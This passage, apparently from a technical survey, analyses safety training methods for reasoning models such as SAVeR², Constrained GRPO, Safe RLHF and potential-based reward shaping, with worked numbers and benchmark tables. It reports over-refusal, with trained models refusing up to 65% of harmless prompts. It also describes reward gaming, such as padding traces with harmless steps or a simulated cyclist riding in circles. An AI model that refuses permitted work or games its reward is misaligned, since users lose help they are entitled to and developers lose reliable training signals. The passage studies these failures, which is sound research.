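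The method adds the four scores with equal weights, so safety has no strict priority. Suppose a trace wrongly concludes that a harmful request is innocent, and the answer then helps with it. This response can earn 1 point out of 4 because it is perfectly consistent. A short refusal after an almost empty trace might also earn 1 point, with half a point because the trace contains nothing harmful, half because the answer avoids the harm, and nothing for consistency or usefulness. STAIR's formula would always rank the refusal higher.

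As in SARA, GRPO turns the total reward into one advantage for the whole response. SAVeR² therefore has no step-level reward, even though it scores the trace and the answer separately.

### Reasoning problems and harmless prompts in the same update

Every update also uses reasoning problems, with verifiable rewards for mathematics and programming. In other subjects, a model compares the responses with reference answers.

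To limit over-refusal, Sun and colleagues can add harmless but alarming-looking prompts from a collection called FalseReject. Three rewards mirror the ones for harmful prompts: one for a trace that concludes the request is harmless, one for an answer that agrees with the trace, and one for an answer that is correct and helpful.

An earlier method, TARS, shows why the mixture of prompts matters. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model with GRPO and a safety reward for its answers. When all the prompts were harmful, the reward quickly reached its maximum, but the responses became very short and the model also refused harmless requests. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate helpfulness reward prevented this. As the share of harmful prompts rose from 10% to 90%, the model became safer but refused more often and reasoned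 more briefly.

The published instructions for judging answers to harmless prompts may work against their purpose. They list five criteria worth 0.2 points each. Two of them reward the model for separating the safe parts of the request from the risky ones and explaining why it could not help with the risky parts. A plain, correct answer to a question with no risky parts would seem to lose 0.4 points.

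### Removing the conflicting part of the safety gradient

A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight in the model increases, and training subtracts a small multiple of it. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, η the learning rate and β the weight on reasoning. The joint update changes the weights by −η(g_s + βg_r), whereas an update for reasoning alone would change them by −ηβg_r. For a small step, the reasoning performance lost by including safety is

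tax of one update ≈ −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩

The inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. If it is positive, the safety update also helps reasoning, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the update harms reasoning.

SAVeR² replaces g_s with the closest vector whose inner product with g_r is not negative. Without a conflict, that vector is g_s itself. With one, it lies on the boundary where the inner product is exactly zero, and the shortest way there is to add some multiple λ of g_r:

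⟨g_s + λg_r, g_r⟩ = 0, so λ = −⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²

Take a model with two weights, where g_r = (0, 2) and g_s = (3, −1). The inner product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of g_r is 4, so λ = 0.5 and the corrected safety gradient is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The correction leaves the first entry alone and removes the part of the second that opposed reasoning. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the estimated effects are:

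| Gradient used in the update | Value | Fall in reasoning loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning alone | (0, 2) | 0.04 |
| Both, uncorrected | (3, 1) | 0.02 |
| Both, corrected | (3, 2) | 0.04 |

The formula predates safety training for language models. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) used it to stop image classifiers from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) corrected both gradients when two tasks conflicted, so that neither task took precedence.

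SAVeR² gives precedence to reasoning. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead protects safety while a user trains the model on another task, by applying the same correction to that task's gradient. With the numbers above, it would leave the safety gradient at (3, −1) and change the other gradient from (0, 2) to (0.6, 1.8). The mathematics doesn't determine which gradient to protect, and a developer who regards safety as the binding requirement might prefer to protect the safety gradient.

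When the conflict is severe, the correction removes most of the safety signal. For example, a safety gradient of (0.5, −1) becomes (0.5, 0) and loses more than half its length. To avoid this, SAVeR² first measures how strongly each reasoning problem conflicts with the safety gradient and drops those that conflict most from the batch. This preserves more of the safety update, but the dropped problems are the ones the update would harm most.

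### What a first-order guarantee leaves open

The calculation uses the slope of the reasoning loss at the current weights, which can change as soon as the weights move. Suppose the reasoning loss near the current point is 2y + 5x², where x and y are the changes in the two weights. Its gradient at the start is (0, 2), as before. The corrected update with η = 0.01 moves x by −0.03 and y by −0.02, and the loss falls by 0.0355 instead of the predicted 0.04. With η = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05. The safety gradient was at right angles to the reasoning gradient in both cases. Yu and colleagues point out that strong curvature can make a first-order estimate understate the harm to the weaker task.

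Sun and colleagues bound the total loss after T updates:

tax ≤ (L/2) × Σ ηₜ² × ‖corrected safety gradient + β × reasoning gradient‖²

Here L limits how fast the gradient can change. A low learning rate helps because the bound depends on its square. But the paper gives no value for L, so the formula doesn't show whether the bound allows a loss of a hundredth of a point or ten points. The proof also assumes the gradient of the full reasoning loss, but the program estimates that gradient from a small batch after dropping the most conflicting problems. Finally, the bound applies to the loss on the training problems, and benchmark scores can move differently.

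SAVeR² leaves another gap in protection because it averages mathematics, coding and other subjects into a single reasoning gradient. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that a single averaged constraint protects average performance, while separate constraints would protect each task. Suppose the mathematics gradient is (0, 4) and the coding gradient is (−2, 0), so their average is (−1, 2). A safety gradient of (3, 2) does not conflict with this average, so SAVeR² leaves it unchanged. The joint update uses (2, 4), which lowers the mathematics loss but raises the coding loss.

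In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of protected data matters. They estimate several gradients from general data and remove every part of the safety gradient that lies along them, whether or not it conflicts. Ordinary preference training for safety cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting a gradient estimated from helpfulness data raised it only to 1.9%, while protecting one estimated from truthfulness data raised it to 3.2%. They warn that the method's guarantee is local and does not extend to every ability, a caution that also applies to SAVeR².

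### Results from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters

The three smaller models are R1-Distill models built on Qwen. The Beyond Safe Answers benchmark measures both whether the answer is safe and whether the reasoning in the trace about the risk is correct. Each cell gives the score before and after SAVeR², in percent.

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 671B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average safety | 31.0 → 82.7 | 44.0 → 92.8 | 60.8 → 94.3 | not reported |
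| Beyond Safe Answers: answers | 51.0 → 95.8 | 71.8 → 98.9 | 85.1 → 99.8 | 94.6 → 98.8 |
| Beyond Safe Answers: traces | 11.0 → 30.6 | 24.6 → 77.9 | 38.4 → 76.3 | 38.0 → 73.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 33.3 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | not reported |
| MATH500 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 94.0 → 93.2 | not reported |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3 → 13.9 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 50.0 → 51.2 | not reported |
| HumanEval | 65.2 → 72.0 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | not reported |
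| MMLU | 41.4 → 40.0 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 67.7 → 64.6 | 86.6 → 85.3 |
| General average | 45.9 → 47.4 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 73.4 → 73.8 | not reported |

Two of the published safety figures look wrong. The paper gives the original 14B model an average of 65.8, but the model's eight scores average 60.8. It also gives the 7B model a trace score of 77.9%, but the printed combined score implies about 72.5% under the paper's formula for combining trace and answer scores. That formula matches the other models' results. Neither error would change the overall findings.

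SAVeR² produced large safety gains at every model size. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also trained the 7B model with ordinary GRPO, using a single score for whether the response was safe. Its answers were safe 98.8% of the time, almost the same as with SAVeR², but only 27.3% of its traces reasoned correctly about the risk. Scoring the trace separately therefore seems to improve reasoning about risk in a way that a single safety score does not. However, the benchmark favours traces that name the risks, which is also what the safety reasoning reward encourages. The smallest model also learned much less of this skill, even though its answers became just as safe.

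DeepSeek-R1's trace score nearly doubled, to 73.0%, compared with 48.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The run took 500 updates on 1,024 chips. The trained model's MMLU score fell by 1.3 points, but Sun and colleagues report no mathematics or coding scores for it, so the largest experiment provides little evidence about reasoning.

Some of the smaller models' benchmark scores changed in ways the averages don't show. The 7B model solved 56 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems after training, down from 66. Chance alone could produce a difference of about ten percentage points between two such scores, so this six-point drop may not be a real loss, but it is too big to ignore. The 14B model's 3.1-point drop on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance, because that test has thousands of questions. The gains on AIME are one problem each.

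Scores also changed little in other tests. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model from a different family, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 95.4% to 95.0%. The 7B model's scores on GDPval and ProfBench, two sets of professional tasks, fell by less than half a point.

### What the ablations show

Sun and colleagues retrained the 7B model, removing one part of the method at a time. The Beyond Safe Answers column gives the combined score for traces and answers.

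| Missing part | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Beyond Safe Answers | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Safety reasoning reward | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 | 34.9 |
| Absence-of-harm reward | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| Consistency reward | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning problems | 98.3 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
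| Gradient protection | 98.9 | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |

The absence-of-harm reward matters most for safe answers. All three safety rewards tested make a large difference to the combined score. Every run included the usefulness reward, so its effect was not measured.

The evidence for the gradient correction is much weaker. On LiveCodeBench, the original model solved 66 problems. Safety training without reasoning problems reduced this to 50, adding reasoning problems raised it to 54, and adding the gradient correction raised it to 56, a gain of two. Removing the consistency reward, which has no obvious connection with coding, lowered the score by six problems. On MATH500, the correction added about 12 correct answers out of 500, a difference that could also be chance. Each result is a single score with no error bars.

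Mixing in general data can dilute the safety signal. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, preference training on safety data raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's StrongReject score from 44.8 to 63.6, but adding 10,000 general examples lowered it to 46.9. Projection using 200 examples for each protected gradient raised it to 72.6. SAVeR² shows no such dilution, perhaps because its reasoning problems have their own rewards and it selects the problems that conflict least with safety.

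### Safety scores and false refusals belong to different models

The main results don't include false refusals, which Sun and colleagues measured separately on three sets of harmless prompts. The last column averages the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak and StrongReject.

| 7B model | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average false refusals | Safe responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
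| Original | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding harmless prompts to the training data more than halved the false refusal rate but lowered safety by about 3 points. The rate was still almost five times the original model's, and it remained highest on FalseReject, even though the harmless prompts came from that collection.

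The StrongReject and WildJailbreak scores in the third row are identical to those in the main results, so the model with an average safety score of 92.8 is almost certainly the one that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues give no mathematics, coding or general knowledge scores for the version that refused 22.3%. The published results therefore don't show whether one model combines the high safety, moderate refusal rate and preserved reasoning.

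### Testing the claim that the tax is gone

The derivation measures the tax against a reasoning-only update, but the reported results compare the finished model with the original, which had no additional reasoning training. By that measure, the tax on the general average is zero for the 1.5B and 14B models and 0.7 points for the 7B model.

That comparison can miss a loss in reasoning performance, because training on the reasoning problems alone might have raised the scores further. No such run exists, so the size of any such loss is unknown. The 1.5B model solved 11 more HumanEval problems after SAVeR², which suggests that it learned from the reasoning data and that a model trained only on that data might have done better than the original.

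The size of the hidden loss also depends on whether the model trains on the reasoning problems, which the paper leaves unclear. In the main text, each update includes the reasoning gradient, so the model does train on them, but the last step of the published algorithm applies only the corrected safety gradient. If the software follows the algorithm, the problems are used only to protect the model's existing skills, and the original model is a fairer baseline.

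A small loss compared with the original model does not prove that the gradient correction worked, either. Jia and colleagues trained the same 7B model with reinforcement learning on safety prompts alone, without gradient correction, and saw no fall in its average reasoning score. Their tests did not include coding, where SAVeR² seems to have had the most trouble.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, offer a cleaner test of gradient projection. They ran GRPO on safety prompts only, with a safety classifier as the judge, so extra reasoning practice could not make up for a loss. Before training, they fed 1,000 general, mathematics and coding examples through the model and recorded the inputs K to each weight matrix W. They then restricted every change Δ to the matrix so that ΔK is close to zero. It follows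 that

(W + Δ)K ≈ WK

and each layer gives nearly the same output for those examples as before. Unlike the guarantee in SAVeR², this one does not depend on taking small steps, although it covers only inputs similar to the recorded ones.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate, HarmBench | 13.8% → 0.5% | 7.5% → 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 81.7% → 82.0% | 75.4% → 76.4% |
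| MATH | 74.8% → 75.1% | 27.6% → 27.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8% → 39.0% | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.1% → 24.1% | 13.4% → 13.4% |

No mathematics or coding score fell by more than 0.7 points. Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO without the projection. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. This comparison is better evidence that projection itself helps than anything in the SAVeR² ablations. But both models were ordinary chat models, which do not write the long traces that safety training might disrupt, and Niu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

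SAVeR² lacks a control run trained on the same reasoning problems without the safety rewards. This run would take little compute at the smaller model sizes, since the 7B run took at most 160 updates on eight GPUs. Testing both models on a coding benchmark with far more than 166 problems would then give a direct estimate of any loss in coding performance from the safety rewards.

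## Constrained GRPO: a limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty

SARA and SAVeR² combine their safety scores using weights that stay fixed during training, so the developer has to guess in advance how much a violation should count. A developer can instead set a limit on violations and let the training program find the weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added such limits to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and tested the method on driving and grade-school mathematics, but none of the mathematics constraints concerned safety.

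### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A constrained decision problem, the framework that *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language model safety, adds a second score, called the cost, and a limit on its average. If J_R is the average reward, J_C the average cost and d the limit, the task is to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

If a response costs 1 when it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, J_C is the violation rate.

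The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. The program first updates the model to increase L, and then updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d))

Here α controls how fast the multiplier moves. With a limit of 2%, α = 5 and a starting weight of 1, four successive updates might look like this:

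| Violation rate | Distance from the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +0.08 | +0.40 | 1.40 |
| 6% | +0.04 | +0.20 | 1.60 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.05 | 1.55 |

As the penalty shrinks, the task reward counts for more.

The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle this can cause, in which the penalty is too weak for a while and then becomes too strong, so the model alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

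### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) established this approach for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Some of the same researchers had tried an adaptive multiplier a few months earlier in *BeaverTails* (2023).

Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a model on each set of judgments. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero. Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average cost.

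Safe RLHF trained the chat model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. On the paper's test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings rose. Each round also added new human labels, and the last two added prompts from people trying to make the model misbehave, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the Lagrange multiplier.

A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the adaptive multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive version still did better in GPT-4's comparisons, possibly because no single weight suits the whole of training. The adaptive weight can be high while the model is unsafe and fall once it has improved.

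A limit on an average cost score is harder to interpret than a limit on a violation rate. If four responses have costs of −6, −6, −6 and +10, their average is −2, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in four is harmful. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues required an average of −3 or lower, a number with no obvious meaning outside their cost model.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a general version of this problem occurs in supervised fine-tuning. They measure how much less likely each safe example response becomes after training. If the limit on the average drop is 0.1, 5% of the examples can each drop by 2 while the rest don't drop at all. Their method instead limits the share of examples whose drop exceeds a chosen threshold.

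*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) drops the adaptive weight and goes back to a fixed penalty.

Safe RLHF assigns both reward and cost at the last token of a response, so it does not score individual steps. Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness, not mathematical reasoning.

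### Standardizing reward and cost separately

Girgis and colleagues use costs of 0 or 1, so each limit is a maximum violation rate. They also make the weights on the reward and the costs add up to 1, so increasing the weight on one constraint leaves less for the reward and the other costs. If the model keeps breaking a limit, the weight on that constraint can come close to 1.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so it matters whether the program combines reward and cost before or after that division:

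- Combining first: A = standardized value of (λ_R × R − λ_C × C)
- Standardizing first: A = λ_R × Z_R − λ_C × Z_C

R and C are the reward and cost of a response, and Z_R and Z_C are the same scores standardized within the group. The table shows four responses with both weights at 0.5.

| Response | R | C | Z_R | Z_C | Advantage, combining first | Advantage, standardizing first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
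| Correct, unsafe | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Correct, safe | 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +0.79 |
| Wrong, safe | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| Wrong, safe | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

If the program combines the reward and penalty first, the unsafe response gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as the two wrong ones, so all three get the same advantage. If it standardizes first, the unsafe response ranks last. The violation is rarer in this group than a correct answer, so it lies further from the average and has a larger effect on the advantage.

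Girgis and colleagues show that combining first is equivalent to giving each standardized score a weight of

λ × σ / σ_S

where σ is the standard deviation of that score within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. In the example, the actual weights are 1.15 for the reward and 1.00 for the cost, although the developer set them equal. Because σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one penalty also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other penalty. The multiplier then loses its intended meaning.

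The order also matters for the false flags described earlier. If the penalty is added before standardizing, one flagged solution among eight correct ones gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty is. Standardizing first gives it −2.65 × λ_C, or about −0.03 with a weight of 0.01, so a small safety weight has only a small effect on problems the model already solves reliably.

Standardizing first also has the drawback that a violation counts for less when more responses in the group break the rule. A lone violation in a group of eight counts for 2.65 times the weight, but if half the responses break the rule, each violation counts for just the weight itself. If all eight do, even a very large multiplier has no effect. The method therefore responds most weakly to the prompts on which the model is least safe.

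Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had already proposed standardizing first in *GDPO*, for several rewards with fixed weights. They point out that GRPO gives two responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, even though the response with a total of 2 meets both goals. Girgis and colleagues add an explanation of why the order matters when the weights are multipliers that change during training.

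### Tests in a grid and on the road

Girgis and colleagues first trained a small agent to cross a 10-by-10 grid. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent also had to keep its battery charged. They set a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Combining first pushed both violation rates close to zero, but training was less stable. Standardizing first let the rates rise towards the limit, and in related runs with different limits, the agent reached the goal more often.

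With fixed weights, a lava penalty of just 0.01 removed nearly all visits to lava when the program combined first. Under Constrained GRPO, violations within the limit carry essentially no penalty, so the model will learn to commit them if they help with the task. A developer who wants near-zero violations can set a stricter limit.

The driving test, NAVSIM-v2, is more realistic. A model with 3 billion parameters reads a traffic scene and plans the next four seconds of driving. The benchmark takes an average of measures such as progress and comfort, then multiplies it by four pass-or-fail checks: avoiding collisions, staying on the road surface, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. Failing any check reduces the scene's score to zero.

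Using this score directly as the reward creates a hard gate, because a plan earns nothing unless it passes every check. The constrained method instead rewards progress, comfort and similar measures, and it sets a limit of 1% on failures for each of three checks. (The model almost always obeyed traffic lights already.)

The first stage of the test uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic scenes in which the car must recover from a poor starting position. The PPO-Lagrangian method in the table uses the same kind of multiplier with PPO, an older alternative to GRPO.

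| Training | Score, first stage | Stays on the road surface, first stage | Progress, first stage | Score, second stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| GRPO with a hard gate | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.381 |
| GRPO with tuned fixed weights, standardizing first | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.536 |
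| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardizing first | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.516 |

The hard gate used the benchmark's own score as the reward, yet training lowered the model's score. Girgis and colleagues explain that the gate doesn't reward partial improvement. A plan that fails one check gets the same reward as a plan that fails four, and if all 16 plans in a group fail at least one check, the model learns nothing from that group. STAIR's priority rule also puts safety first, but it still distinguishes between unsafe answers.

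Constrained GRPO had the best score in the first stage, although it did not meet its limits on the test scenes. Its plans left the road surface in 7.2% of cases, against a limit of 1%. The model also made less progress than before training, as one would expect from stricter driving. Most of the gain in the first stage came from replacing fixed weights with limits. Standardizing first added 0.03 in that stage and 0.08 in the second, where PPO-Lagrangian scored slightly higher than Constrained GRPO. The results have no error bars.

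A less drastic gate can work. Liu and colleagues found that a model often improves an easy reward at the expense of a harder one, even when the harder one has a larger weight. They therefore gave the easy reward only to responses that did well enough on the hard one, and gave the hard reward regardless. Applied to safety, this rule could score unsafe responses 0, safe but wrong ones 1, and safe and correct ones 2. The model could then still learn from a group with no correct answers, provided some of the responses were safe. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of rule on mathematics with a length limit, not on safety.

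### Mathematics with correctness as a constraint

For the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K. The main reward was for short responses, and the constraints required the answer to be correct, follow the specified format and be an integer. Reasoning accuracy, usually the main reward, was therefore protected by a limit on violations instead.

The limits on format and integer errors were 1% for every model. The target for correct answers was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. The table shows the share of correct answers on test problems.

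| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Average length, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 tokens |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, standardizing first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 tokens |

At 7B, GDPO's responses were half as long as those from Constrained GRPO, but its accuracy was about 12 points lower. A heavier weight on correctness might have narrowed that gap. Constrained GRPO and PPO-Lagrangian were effectively tied at this size, with a difference of about five problems, but PPO-Lagrangian was well behind on the smaller models.

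The last two rows are the best evidence for standardizing first, because both methods had the same targets. The gain was 5 to 7 points on the smaller models and almost 16 on the largest. But all three models met their correctness targets on the training problems and missed them on the test problems, by about 4, 10 and 6 points. Enforcing a limit during training does not guarantee the same rate on new prompts. The gap could be much larger for safety, where users may write prompts unlike the training data.

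These results provide little evidence about how much adding safety constraints reduces reasoning accuracy. The experiment had no safety constraint and no comparison run trained on correctness alone, so we can't tell from the table how much the other goals reduced accuracy. The rewards came from outside checks, and the program counted violations once per response.

The reversed roles do suggest another way to control the safety tax. A developer could reward safety and require the model to keep at least its original accuracy on reasoning problems. The multiplier would then raise the weight on reasoning whenever accuracy fell below that level. SAVeR² also protects reasoning, but it uses the estimated effect of each update, whereas this method would use measured accuracy.

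*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes Safety-GRPO, a theoretical version of GRPO that uses multipliers to penalize unsafe final answers. However, the paper's experiments on language models test methods that reward agreement between answers, not Safety-GRPO.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot forbid harm

Extra rewards for individual steps can change what a model learns in unintended ways. In a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but was not penalized for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

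Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The developer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and it is 1 in the example below. A cyclist who completes a circle returns to the same potential and so gains nothing.

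Over a complete response, the extra rewards cancel. If Φ₀ is the potential of the prompt and the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (0 − Φ_last) = −Φ₀

This sum depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response. Suppose the potential is a judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how safe the text is so far. The table compares two responses to a harmful request when the task reward counts only correctness.

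| Response | Potential from prompt to end | Extra reward for each step | Sum | Task reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and harmful | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0 | +0.1, +0.1, −1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The refusal earns small rewards for its safe steps but loses them at the end, so the harmful response still scores 1 point more, as it would without the extra rewards. A constraint in this form therefore cannot forbid anything that the original reward favours.

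Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee for every decision problem. A term that makes harmful behaviour less attractive than it is under the task reward alone therefore can't be potential-based, so it loses the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. A potential-based safety term has no safety tax at the optimum, but it also doesn't make the best behaviour any safer.

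Potential-based shaping can still affect the path to the optimum. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, so a shaped model might be safer at that point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In GRPO with whole-response rewards, shaping doesn't have even this temporary effect, because it adds the same term to every response's reward and subtracting the group's average removes it.

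Dai and colleagues call their fixed-weight comparison "reward shaping" and cite the 1999 paper. The name can be confusing because they subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, which is an ordinary penalty. Unlike a potential-based term, this penalty can change which response is best.

### What a limit on single steps would require

Girgis and colleagues write that their analysis extends easily to costs for single actions, but they tested only costs for whole responses. A version for reasoning would treat each sentence or paragraph as an action, as *Attention as a Compass* (2025) does, and give each one a cost. A judge could assign each cost directly, or the program could derive it from the final outcome.

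*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) uses the second approach for correctness. It rewards each step for the change in the probability of reaching a correct answer, and these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the starting probability. The same method could spread the cost of a safety violation over the steps that led to it. Suppose the probability that a response ends in a violation is 10% at the start, 15% after the first step, 70% after the second and 100% after the third, which completes the violation. The step costs are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.30, which add up to 0.90. The potential in the previous example ended at zero, but here the last value is the real outcome, so the violation still counts. Estimating the probabilities would require either many completions from each step, as in STAIR, or a trained predictor.

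The program would also have to give each step its own advantage. Take the four responses from the earlier example and divide each into four steps, with a single harmful step in the correct but unsafe response. If the program standardizes the costs over all 16 steps, charges each cost only to its own step and keeps both weights at 0.5, the advantages are:

| Steps | Whole-response cost | Step-level cost |
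| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful step in the correct response | −0.37 | −1.44 |
| Three harmless steps in the same response | −0.37 | +0.63 |
| All steps in the correct, safe response | +0.79 | +0.63 |
| All steps in the wrong, safe responses | −0.21 | −0.37 |

The main attraction of a step-level constraint is that the harmless steps keep their credit for the correct answer, while the penalty falls on the harmful one. But the calculation leaves out the earlier steps that set up the harmful one. Costs based on changes in probability would partly correct this.

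The limit can apply to the share of steps or the share of responses that contain a violation, and a 2% limit on steps is far more permissive than a 2% limit on responses. If violations are independent and each response has 40 steps, a 2% step limit lets 55% of responses contain at least one violation. Keeping that share at 2% would require a step limit of about 0.05%. A limit on the share of harmful steps also gives the model an incentive to add harmless steps, which lower the share without removing any harm.

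A stricter design would apply a limit in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that a limit on the total cost of a sequence can hold even when some individual steps are unsafe. Enforcing a limit everywhere requires a separate multiplier for each state, so developers train a neural network to produce the multipliers. These networks tend to make training oscillate, because a change meant for one state also affects similar ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reduce the oscillation by adding a squared penalty for violations and training the network to match calculated targets. They designed this method for control problems with continuous states. In language, almost every partial reasoning trace is new, so the network would have to set multipliers for text it wasn't trained on.

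*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies one multiplier to the predicted cost of each action and adjusts that multiplier after deployment. This is simpler than using a network of multipliers, but it still needs a predictor that can identify costly actions in advance.

Judge errors are a more serious problem for a limit than for a fixed penalty. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, even completely safe reasoning will appear to break a 0.05% limit. The multiplier will keep rising, and because the weights in Constrained GRPO add up to 1, the weight on correct reasoning will shrink towards zero. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that one unreachable limit can stall training. If the limit applies to responses with any flagged step, false flags again push the model towards short answers. A developer would therefore need to measure the judge's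 false-flag rate on harmless mathematics and coding traces before choosing a limit.

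## Moral values as rewards in games and ethical dilemmas

A limit on violations requires a definition of a violation. Moral violations are harder to define than driving off the road or making an arithmetic error, because people disagree about moral standards. Researchers have tried moral rules in games, where a program can score every action, and in written dilemmas, where a model must reason to a choice.

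### Jiminy Cricket: a ban on immoral actions

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open the door" and earns points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. They graded harmful acts from 1 to 3, with theft a 2 and murder a 3. The games' points are a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points along expert routes were immoral.

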